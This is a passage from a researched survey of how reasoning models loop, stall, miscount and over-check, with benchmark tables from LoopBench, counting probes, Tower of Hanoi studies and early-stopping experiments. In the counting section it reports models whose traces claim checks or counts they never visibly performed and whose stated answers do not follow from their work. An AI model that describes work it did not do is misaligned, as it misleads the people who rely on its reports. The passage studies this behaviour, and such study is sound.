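Errors in learning can start a loop, but the repeated text helps keep it going. Later in the divisibility problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to list the sets of three digits from 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 that add up to 17. It found all three (8 + 6 + 3, 8 + 5 + 4 and 7 + 6 + 4) and then kept rechecking them instead of moving on. When Pipis and colleagues had the teacher continue the trace from this point, all five of its greedy continuations got stuck in the same loop. The teacher had escaped easily from the earlier contradiction, so the pages of repetition in between may have caused it to get stuck here.

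In both looping traces they examined, the probability of the top token rose towards 1 after the final loop began. They reproduced this on the star graph by making one training walk in a thousand go back and forth endlessly between the start and the centre. The change was too small to affect the first few moves noticeably, but the longer a walk had been looping, the more probable another return became. At T = 0.2, the average number of returns rose from about 6 to 34. Some passages in ordinary training text repeat many times, and these could have the same effect on a language model.

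In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied loops in more detail using LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks they designed to provoke loops. Three of its seven task types are calculations to hundreds of digits (square roots, long division and Newton's method). The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, path planning on a grid, and logic puzzles in which people reason about what others know. The model is instructed not to skip any steps.

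The study distinguished numerical loops, in which a block of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which whole sentences repeat. Open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and commercial ones at their default settings.

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Reasoning | 27.8% | 13.4% |
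| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Reasoning | 13.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | No reasoning training | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No reasoning training | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Commercial, reasoning on | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Commercial, reasoning on | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops occur in every type of model, but statement loops occur mostly in reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues found that reasoning models looped more than ordinary chat models from the same families. They point out that reasoning traces contain a lot of restatement and backtracking, which gives a model trained on them easy steps to fall back on.

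We can infer little about ordinary use from these rates. At the same settings, no model looped on more than three of the 30 problems from AIME 2025. Some of the tasks are also flawed. One published example is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer would have 700 zeros after the decimal point and could be counted as a numerical loop. In another, the model has to cross a four-dimensional grid from a corner where the coordinates add up to 0 to one where they add up to 36. Each move changes the sum by 1, and every point in between with a sum divisible by 3 is forbidden. No route can get past a sum of 3, so the puzzle has no solution.

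Duan and colleagues trace statement loops to an impasse, in which the model has not found a solution but does not stop. Before a loop began, words such as "But", "Wait" and "Maybe" became unusually frequent and received an unusual share of the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. A comparison of 50 looping traces with 50 others showed the same pattern. Numerical loops had a different trigger, the repeating digits that long calculations often produce.

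In the looping traces that Duan and colleagues plotted, semantic repetition came before word-for-word repetition. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence and sorted the sentences of a trace into 200 groups with similar activations. The model began cycling through the same few groups while its sentences still differed in wording, and the sentences themselves repeated only later. The team used this delay to build an early-warning method.

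Researchers have attributed the persistence of loops to what they call V-shaped attention. In their measurements, the model attended mainly to the first few tokens of the text and the most recent 128. Once a loop fills those 128 tokens with copies of one sentence, the copies receive most of the attention and make another copy more probable, which pushes out more of the older text. This explanation is plausible but rests on observation. The same V shape appears in normal text, and the researchers did not alter the attention to see whether a loop would break. Their description of loops as "nearly inescapable" applies only when nobody intervenes. When they inserted a sentence telling one 7-billion-parameter model to conclude, it finished its reasoning in about four out of five statement loops, though not necessarily with a correct answer.

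### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, but Duan and colleagues reported no significant link between looping and model size. They concluded that loops come from the way models generate text, not from limited capacity. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) counted how many failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems kept returning to a line of reasoning that the model had already found to be wrong. Sorting all three sets of results by model family removes most of the disagreement.

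| Model | Pipis and colleagues: all AIME responses | Wolf and colleagues: failed AIME responses | Duan and colleagues: statement loops | Duan and colleagues: numerical loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 76% | 83% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 49% | 52% | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | – | 44% | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 37% | – | 36.0% | 14.0% |
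| Qwen3-8B | – | – | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 4.3% | 26.4% |

Within each family, larger models score lower on every measure of repeated statements or ideas. Numerical loops do not follow this pattern, and among the Qwen3 models they become more common with size at all three temperatures that Duan and colleagues tested. Combining the two kinds of repetition hides both trends, giving totals of 29%, 27% and 31% for the three Qwen3 models. A larger model may carry a long calculation further before stopping, which would produce more repeating digits, some of them correct, but nobody has tested this explanation.

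Comparing different families also obscures the effect of size. Another model in LoopBench, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, looped on 15% of the tasks, while the distilled 32B model looped on 50%. The way a model learned to reason can outweigh a fourfold difference in size. Decoding settings also differed, since the AIME figures in the table come from greedy decoding, while Duan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The evidence therefore supports the claim by Pipis and colleagues only within a model family, where larger models get stuck repeating statements less often.

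### Retrying without finding the first mistake

A model can also stall without repeating itself, as in the Countdown trace, where it tried one way after another to make 168. Wolf and colleagues analysed mathematically when such retrying should help. In their theory, an attempt is a sequence of up to n steps. After each failure, the model marks one step as wrong, which makes it less likely to take that step again from the same position.

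The number of attempts a model needs depends on which wrong step it marks. If it often marks the first one, it rules out everything that could follow from that step. The number of attempts needed then grows only polynomially with the number of steps, n, even on problems where the chance of success in a single attempt shrinks exponentially. But if the model marks only errors in the second half of an attempt until it has eliminated them all, and every wrong path offers at least two ways to continue at each step, it has at least 2^(n/2) late branches to eliminate. The probability of a correct first step does not change until the model has made that many attempts, which is 1,024 for a 20-step problem.

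In the search for 168, rejecting 86 + 82 rules out only one way of splitting the target, and the model can go on to the next. Recognising that splitting into pairs was a poor approach would have ruled out all of them at once.

The theory assumes that a model responds to a marked error in a simple, consistent way, which real models may not do. Wolf and colleagues also inserted a single mistake into chains of arithmetic or algebra and found that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, could sometimes identify the first error. Real models can therefore find some early errors, but a planted arithmetic slip is much easier to find than a poor choice of method.

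### Why training does not teach models to give up

A model that keeps failing could end its response by admitting that it has no answer. Guan and colleagues argue that the usual rewards in reinforcement learning discourage this. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and an admission of failure both get 0. An attempt with probability q of success therefore gets q on average, which is never less than the reward for admitting failure, however small q is.

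The training algorithm makes matters worse on the hardest problems. DeepSeek's method scores each attempt by comparing its reward with the average for its group of 16. If all 16 fail, they receive the same accuracy reward, so training does not favour a short failure over a long loop.

Guan and colleagues changed the rewards to +1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting failure and −1 for a wrong answer. If an attempt has probability q of being correct, its average reward is then q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. This is negative when q is less than one half, so the model then does better on average by admitting failure.

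The new rewards were not enough by themselves, because training can't reinforce admissions of failure if no attempt in a group contains one. The team's method, CaRL (Capability-aligned Reinforcement Learning), uses every failed attempt to create an example of giving up. It keeps the reasoning, removes the final answer, adds an apology for not solving the problem, and has the model summarise how far it got. This new version earns 0 and joins the group alongside the original, which earns −1.

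They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on Countdown puzzles. The futile rate is again the share of wrong answers among all wrong answers and refusals.

| Model and training | Correct | Refused | Futile rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 59.7% | 13.9% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for correct answers only | 64.1% | 0.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 62.7% | 0.5% | 99.0% |
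| Qwen3-8B, CaRL | 61.0% | 37.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 63.3% | 7.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, reward for correct answers only | 56.4% | 2.2% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 68.2% | 24.6% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, CaRL | 67.3% | 32.5% | 1.0% |

Rewarding only correct answers nearly eliminated refusals in both models, as expected from the incentive argument. CaRL increased refusals without reducing accuracy on these puzzles. Its results for the 8B model are probably slightly better than reported, because the accuracy and refusal figures imply a futile rate of about 5%.

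The 8B model's response to the new rewards alone is harder to explain. Guan and colleagues say that refusals were too rare for the model to learn from, but it refused 13.9% of puzzles before training and only 0.5% afterwards. Even when the reward for an admission was 0.5, which makes an attempt worthwhile only above a 75% chance of success, the futile rate was 98%. The 8B model did not learn to act on the new rewards without the added examples.

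CaRL's benefits carried over only partly to other tasks. On Sudoku, which the models had not seen in training, the 8B model's futile rate fell from 89% to 43% and the 14B model's from 80% to 36%, but the 14B model's accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points. Fine-tuning the models on examples of correct answers and suitable refusals transferred much worse. Both models then refused at least 90% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none. On AIME 2024, CaRL reduced the 8B model's average response length by 16% and its accuracy from 75.4% to 74.6%.

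The method also does more to change how a failed trace ends than to prevent the stall. Each added example keeps all the failed reasoning and changes only what follows, so it teaches the model to admit failure after a long search. The shorter responses suggest the model also learned to stop somewhat earlier, but Guan and colleagues did not measure how much of the remaining reasoning made progress.

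### Getting stuck near an almost-correct answer

Some models reason by repeatedly updating a hidden state, a large array of numbers, instead of writing out their steps. When the state settles, they convert it into an answer. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026), from William Gilpin's group at the University of Texas at Austin, examines why such models sometimes take far longer than usual to settle. The group tested small models on Sudoku, mazes, visual puzzles and Countdown. One was Parcae, a looped language model with 140 million parameters.

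For each puzzle, the team kept the model fixed, varied the starting values of the hidden state across a fine grid, and counted the updates before the answer stopped changing. Neighbouring starting points needed similar numbers of updates on easy puzzles, but on hard ones a tiny change in the starting point could greatly increase the number. A map of these counts for hard puzzles showed intricate patterns that often resembled fractals.

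The delays came from saddle points. The hidden state approached a saddle point, stayed near it for a while and then moved away, much as a ball rolling up to a mountain pass slows near the top before rolling off to one side. When the researchers converted the hidden states near these points into answers, they got almost correct solutions, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit or maze routes that led to a dead end.

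One experiment suggests that such delays come with the ability to correct mistakes. The team trained a small model to solve systems of eight equations in eight unknowns, where each unknown could be 0, 1 or 2. Early in training, the hidden state settled smoothly on a nearby answer, which was usually wrong. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers became saddle points, which no longer held the state permanently. The model began to reach the correct answer, but the state often took a long detour past the wrong answers where it used to settle.

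These findings apply directly only to models that update a hidden state in this way. Lai and colleagues suggest that the same principle holds for reasoning models in general, but they did not test any model that writes a long chain of thought. They also excluded from their statistics any set of starting points from which fewer than 90% of runs reached the model's final solution or more than 1% ran out of time. Their results therefore explain why a search that eventually settles can take so long, but are much weaker evidence about searches that never end.

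## When a model counts or tallies, does the number come from its steps?

A running count can keep rising correctly, and so look like clear progress, while the work behind it goes wrong. Models also sometimes give a final number that their visible steps never produced. Observers have found both problems by checking counts, which they can often do exactly by counting the same items or replaying the same moves in a program.

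### A tally that counts its own lines

In an invented example, a model must count the primes below 30, and it numbers each prime as it lists it. The ten primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29.

| Counter | Number listed | Problem | Different primes found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 | None | 7 |
| 8 | 13 | Already listed | 7 |
| 9 | 23 | The model has skipped 19 | 8 |
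| 10 | 27 | Not prime (3 × 9) | 8 |
| 11 | 29 | None | 9 |

The counter never slips, since the list really does have 11 entries. To see how far it can be from the true total, let V be the number of different correct items on the list, R the number of repeats, W the number of wrong items and M the number of items missed. The counter reads V + R + W and the true total is V + M, so

counter − true total = R + W − M

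Here the difference is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the model had stopped one line earlier, it would have missed 29 as well as 19, and the errors would have cancelled out. The counter would then have shown the right answer, 10, even though the list had only eight of the ten primes.

*BeyondBench* (2025) shows a model's attempt at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solver must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for the seven disks in this example. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered without reasoning first and numbered its moves. The first 22 were correct, but move 23 put disk 5 on a peg that already held the smaller disk 3. The model kept numbering illegal moves until line 63, where it wrote that all the disks had reached the last peg, although 63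 moves are enough for only six disks.

### How far models can count

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested counting in its simplest form by giving 205 models sequences such as "a, a, a, a" and asking how many times the symbol appeared. The sequences grew one item at a time, from one item to a maximum of 3,000, and the models could not use tools. Dai and Fan define a model's counting capacity as the length of the longest sequence it can count exactly more than half the time.

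The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96. Accuracy usually stayed near 100% and then fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth of the capacity. Capacity depends on the symbols. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

Dai and Fan could compare 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

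The models used most of the extra tokens to count the same items again. Listing each item once takes three or four tokens per item, but six reasoning models that Dai and Fan examined used between 9 and 230 while their answers were still reliable. Just past the limit, one model's median use jumped from 1,400 tokens to 21,000.

Dai and Fan attribute the limit on counting to the items being identical. A model can write "37" partway through, but it can't match that number to a particular "a" in the sequence. They tested this by giving three models tasks in which every step refers to a distinct piece of the input: following a chain of words that point to one another, keeping a running total, and stepping through a machine with four states. In seven of the nine tests, the models had not reached a limit by 320 steps, and in the other two the limits were 276 and 299 steps. Claude Sonnet 5, which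 had a counting capacity of 89, followed chains of about 300 links. Models can therefore carry a result through hundreds of written steps when each step refers to something they can find again.

### Where the wrong counts came from

To see what models wrote when they miscounted, Dai and Fan retrieved stored traces for 117 of the 122 tests run with reasoning on. They took up to 16 traces per model, spread evenly over sequence length, 1,728 in total. They classified all 697 incorrect traces and 305 correct ones near or above the model's capacity, using a language model to help apply fixed criteria.

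In 434 of the 697 incorrect traces (62%), the returned number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. This happened in four ways:

- **Narration without arithmetic.** The trace describes counting but contains no count. One model, given 37 items, wrote that it had performed "multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count" and answered 36. The trace showed no working, and the model's capacity was 119.
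- **Truncation.** The trace ends before the count does, usually because the model has run out of tokens.
- **Contradiction.** The working leads to one number and the model answers with another, as in the thrashing between 24 and 48.
- **Ratification.** The model names a number before it has counted anything, and every later check agrees with it. Agreement between several methods is weak evidence here, because the model already has the number it expects each method to give.

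Dai and Fan also sorted all 697 incorrect traces by what went wrong, including those whose answer did follow from the visible steps.

| What went wrong | Traces |
|---|---|
| The model named a number first and then confirmed it | 57 |
| The model described a method without carrying it out | 47 |
| The model miscopied the sequence and counted its copy | 26 |
| The model's numbered list ran past the end of the sequence | 96 |
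| The model's numbered list stopped at a round number | 125 |
| The model counted in groups and got the size of the last one wrong | 95 |
| The model used a valid formula with a number it had not measured | 56 |
| The model kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens | 140 |
| The model's number never reached its final response | 55 |

The three kinds of error involving copies and numbered lists account for 247 traces, more than a third. In these, as in the invented tally, the counter tracks what the model has written instead of what the model was asked to count. One model counted to 1,000 and then wrote, "Okay, that was a simulation of counting to 1000." This kind of list resembles the numerical loops in long arithmetic, except that each line has a new number.

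The 62% may include traces that ran out of tokens, which is a less surprising failure than giving a number that doesn't follow from the steps. The last two rows of the table cover 195 traces in which the model never finished or never delivered its answer. Even if all 195 are among the 434, 239 of the other 502 incorrect traces (48%) have underivable answers. At least 135 of those 239 must be traces in which the model did some counting or calculation, since only 104 traces fall in the first two rows.

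The model may also have done some of the missing work where readers can't see it. Some providers release only a summary of the model's reasoning, and a summary could easily replace a real count with a statement that the model counted. The finding therefore concerns what a reader can verify, and doesn't establish that the model did no counting internally.

### Correct answers without a count

Models also gave correct answers without finishing a count. This was true of 30 of the 80 correct answers that Dai and Fan found above a model's capacity. One model with a capacity of 132 had to count 198 items. It abandoned its tally at 93 and then gave the correct answer, writing "I'll settle on 198 as my count".

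Dai and Fan conclude that such a trace records a number the model already had. That is plausible, since a blind guess would be very unlikely to be 198. But these 30 traces stand out partly because they were correct. A model whose estimates are usually a few items off will sometimes be exactly right, so the trace could also record a good estimate that happened to be correct.

Wrong answers can also contain accurate information. In one test, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 56 answers past its limit. Only nine were right, but 49 had the correct last digit. Of the 47 wrong answers, 32 were exactly 100 too low. These errors are too regular to be random guesses, but the final number alone does not show where the model kept track of the units or where it lost the hundred.

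Below their capacity, models mostly wrote short counts or just stated the number, and several used the same template above it. A reader could not have told from the style of the trace which counts to trust.

### Puzzles in which a program can check every move

A list of moves gives an observer more to work with than a bare count. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely debated study from Apple, used four puzzles whose moves a program can replay:

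- the Tower of Hanoi;
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap sides along a line;
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present;
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The program found the first illegal move in each solution and also checked the candidate solutions that models wrote while reasoning. The team collected 25 responses per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

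Each model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted eight or more disks, almost none of the candidate solutions anywhere in its traces were correct. Measured by the state of the task, these traces stalled, and Shojaee and colleagues report that the model often fixated on an early wrong attempt.

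Models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which accuracy collapsed, they unexpectedly began to write less, despite having plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. In the counting study, by contrast, token use jumped as models passed their limit. A sudden change in length may indicate that a model is failing, but whether the length rises or falls depends on the model and the task.

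Shojaee and colleagues also gave models the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt. The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes, so their main difficulty was carrying out the steps rather than discovering them.

### Which objections survive?

**Output limits.** Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, argues that the models ran out of output tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows a full solution for 12 disks but not for 13. The objection is correct for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed those with more than 12 disks. But the solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models chose to stop early, quoting one that wrote "to avoid making this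 too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early would explain an unfinished list, but not the illegal moves that typically appeared around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) generalises this: a boat for four or more can carry any number of pairs across, while a smaller boat for k people can carry at most 2k − 1 pairs. Scoring models as failures on the impossible versions was clearly a mistake, and Shojaee and colleagues now analyse only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Their main finding on River Crossing still holds, because most models already failed with three pairs, which take 11 crossings.

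**Missing tools.** When Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, their accuracy was very high, but there were too few trials to estimate it reliably. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a River Crossing puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three. Without tools, the model failed and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a boat for four, after a simulation exposed a flaw in its original plan. GPT-4o had the same tool but submitted an invalid solution to that puzzle.

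These results show that a model that fails to write out a long solution may still be able to solve the problem. They don't overturn the original result, which concerned what models can do in text alone. They also agree with it that models can know the procedure and still fail to carry it out by hand.

Khan and colleagues also argued that small mistakes could add up to a sudden collapse in accuracy. If each move is correct with probability p, a solution of m moves is correct with probability pᵐ. Each extra disk on the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles m, which roughly squares the chance of success. With p = 0.999, a model would solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. A sharp fall in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped reasoning.

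But a constant error rate does not fit all the results. If first errors usually came around move 40, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should fail about half of all five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, yet it solved nearly all of them. It also made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but after more than 100 moves with ten. The chance of a mistake seems to depend on the puzzle's size as well as the number of moves.

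*The Illusion of Thinking* still shows that reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in text, even with instructions, and that longer traces did not fix this. It does not establish a fundamental limit on their reasoning.

### How do newer models do?

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution, and relabelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. The results fitted a model in which small random errors build up, which supports that explanation, at least for this version of the puzzle.

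*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, among them the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and the Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on easy versions but dropped abruptly on harder ones, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Utsho and colleagues take the abrupt collapse as a sign that models match patterns instead of following an algorithm. But a system that follows the right algorithm with rare slips would also collapse abruptly, as the calculation with p = 0.999 shows. The study also kept the token limit fixed as the puzzles grew, so output limits could have affected results on the hardest versions.

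The problem therefore still existed in early 2026, but neither study covers the models released later that year. The best evidence on newer models is Dai and Fan's comparison. In it, the models carried out around 300 steps when each step had a distinct label, but often lost count of identical items well before that point.

### What can a tally certify?

A counter shows only how many entries the model has numbered. If a program confirms that the entries are correct and all different, the true total is at least that number. The invented tally contains nine valid primes, so there are at least nine primes below 30. Showing that there are exactly ten requires a separate check that none are missing, such as testing every number below 30.

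A complete list of moves proves that the puzzle is solved if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal, however the model came up with the list. If the list is unfinished, legal moves show only that the model has followed the rules so far. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the smallest disk can move from peg A to B, then to C, then back to A. All three moves are legal, but they leave the puzzle where it started. To measure progress, a program has to calculate how many moves remain from the current position.

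The checking program also has to encode the right rules. In Checker Jumping, a checker may jump only over one of the opposite colour, but Utsho and colleagues' published checking procedure accepts a jump over either colour. Their paper also presents an unfinished list as finished. They describe how to measure 4 litres with 3- and 5-litre jugs and say that the final state has 4 litres in the larger jug. The last state they list has 2 litres in the smaller jug and 5 in the larger, so one more pour is needed.

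When the items are identical, a reader can check almost nothing in the trace. Even a copy of the sequence may be wrong. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the items into a tool call, one began to drop whole blocks after 420 items and the other began to duplicate them after 448. It is safer to run a program on the original input than on a copy the model has retyped.

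## Do repeated checks change anything?

Reasoning models often go on checking after they have an answer, like the one that kept rechecking its total of 6300. A check that leaves the earlier result unchanged is confirmatory, and one that changes it is corrective. In the mathematics traces that researchers have examined, the great majority of checks are confirmatory. Checking can still be worthwhile, depending on how often the model is wrong, how often a check finds the mistake and how much harm an undetected mistake would do.

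### Comparing one answer with the next

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) split each trace into lines and had a language model mark every line that gave an answer to the problem. The model only had to recognise the quantity the problem asked for, not solve the problem. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 answers marked in a sample of 100 traces. A program then compared every marked answer with the answer key. Kang and colleagues treated the text between two successive answers as one check, with five possible outcomes.

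| Earlier answer | Next answer | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Correct | Corrective |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Changes the answer without fixing it |
| Correct | Wrong | Damages the answer |

They use "corrective" only for a change from wrong to right. The method compares written answers, so it would miss a check that changed the model's internal state but not the text, as some "wait" moments appear to do.

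The study tested eight open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, Olympiad Bench and Math500. Each model produced 3,427 traces. Over 90% of the checks confirmed the answer already given, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

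The 2% is a share of all checks, but only checks on wrong answers can correct an error. If 80% of the answers being checked are right, 2% of all checks is 10% of the checks on wrong answers. Kang and colleagues measured the correction rate after wrong answers directly, in models they had trained for another experiment. The next answer was correct only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time.

Models also checked more on the easier problems. On Math500, they reached a first answer early and then made many checks, while on AIME they spent more of the trace reaching a first answer.

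### What stopping early saves and costs

If most checks change nothing, software could end the reasoning at the first answer. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them. In one version, the reasoning stopped at the first answer. In another, a second small model read the problem beforehand and predicted whether checking would help. If it predicted that checking would help, the reasoning could continue to the third answer.

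| Setting | Correct | Wrong | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 84.7% | 15.3% | 15,125 |
| Stop at the first answer | 80.9% | 19.1% | 10,601 |
| Stop at the first or third answer | 81.8% | 18.2% | 11,414 |

Stopping at the first answer uses 29.9% fewer tokens but lowers accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, which means a quarter more wrong answers. The selective version uses 24.5% fewer tokens and lowers accuracy by 2.9 points. On Math500, stopping at the first answer halves the tokens and more than doubles the error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%.

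In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measure how far models continue past the correct answer. They divide the position of the step in which the correct answer first appears by the total number of steps, so a ratio of 1 means that the answer came in the last step. For each of the three models they tested on Math500, the ratio was below 1 in more than half of the correct responses. One response contained the answer after 500 tokens and continued for another 452. However, a ratio just below 1 may only reflect a closing sentence. The calculation also requires an answer key, so a model can't use it to determine when to stop.

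Some of this text is avoidable. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B partly on short traces that the model itself assigned a high probability. Its average response on Math500 shrank from 5,640 tokens to 3,015, while accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.0%. On AIME 2025, responses shrank by 45% and accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.6%.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models tend to give the first word of a check a lower probability when the check merely affirms earlier work. They tested a simpler intervention that needs no training, which was to block the word "wait" whenever its probability was low. This shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, at nearly the same accuracy.

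### Why traces full of checks still help in training

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the checks are useful as training material. They took correct traces that stated the right answer more than six times and cut them after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each, ranging from 6,754 problems in the set with the shortest traces to 3,405 in the set with the longest.

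Kang and colleagues trained two chat models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on sets of reasoning traces of different lengths. The longest traces gave the best results, although they covered half as many problems. Models trained on them scored an average of 4.05 percentage points higher than models trained on the shortest. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and better checking accounted for 0.3. They suggest that a trace with many checks exposes the model to several ways of solving one problem, but they did not test this explanation.

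Training on examples of successful correction gave no additional benefit. When the team varied the share of training traces containing a corrective check from 0% to 100%, accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points for either model, with no consistent trend, and the models did not get better at fixing wrong answers. Later checks also changed little in two models compared before and after reinforcement learning. Their contribution grew by 0.3 and 0.1 points, while first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points.

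### Checks in the middle of a solution

Models also check intermediate results before they reach an answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to identify the steps in which a model comments on its own reasoning and sort them into rethinks, which change the approach, and rechecks, which test an earlier result. In Qwen3-8B's traces, rechecks made up about 40% to 58% of these steps, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

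To find out whether the rechecks mattered, the team trained a classifier to spot the start of one. Each time it did, the software inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking and that the model should proceed. This shortened the traces of three models by 11% to 13% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, so some rechecks that look redundant are needed.

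A selective version suppressed a recheck only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar rechecks in a store of 10,000 earlier ones had been unnecessary. Average accuracy changed by +0.5, −0.9 and +0.6 points in the three models, and the traces were 8% to 9% shorter. The paper's headline saving of "up to 20.3%" comes from suppressing every recheck. The selective method saved at most 16.8% on any set of problems.

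The wording of the inserted sentence mattered. When the software inserted only "No need to check", the model sometimes immediately wrote that it would check again, and the two could keep interrupting each other.

Stopping at the first answer, as Kang and colleagues did, lowers accuracy more than suppressing every recheck. Long and colleagues argue that this is because it also removes useful rethinking, but the figures for Qwen3-8B don't clearly support that explanation. Both methods lost about one percentage point of accuracy for every 8% of tokens saved, so the larger loss may simply come from cutting more tokens.

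### Correct answers that the model passes over

The usual complaint about models in mathematics is that they keep confirming a right answer. In the Japanese riddles that Mizumoto and colleagues used, models sometimes abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. The four models varied widely in how often they did this.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers after writing the right one |
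|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 42 | 157 | 48 (31%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 29 | 172 | 9 (5%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 61 | 140 | 35 (25%) |
| Grok 4 | 72 | 122 | 48 (39%) |

Grok 4 would have solved 62% of the riddles instead of 37% if it had accepted the right answer whenever it wrote it. Mizumoto and colleagues describe their counts as a lower bound because searching for the exact answer misses paraphrases, although passing mentions could also inflate the counts.

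The type of problem probably matters. A model can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but the riddles depend on puns and the shapes of written characters, so the model has nothing to calculate and must recognise that an answer fits.

### When a prompt asks for self-critique

Asking a model to check its work can make its reasoning worse. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, tested three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on word problems, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. Three other language models scored every step as wrong, partly flawed or correct. Telling the models to critique their reasoning or verify each step lowered the average score in 78% of model-task combinations.

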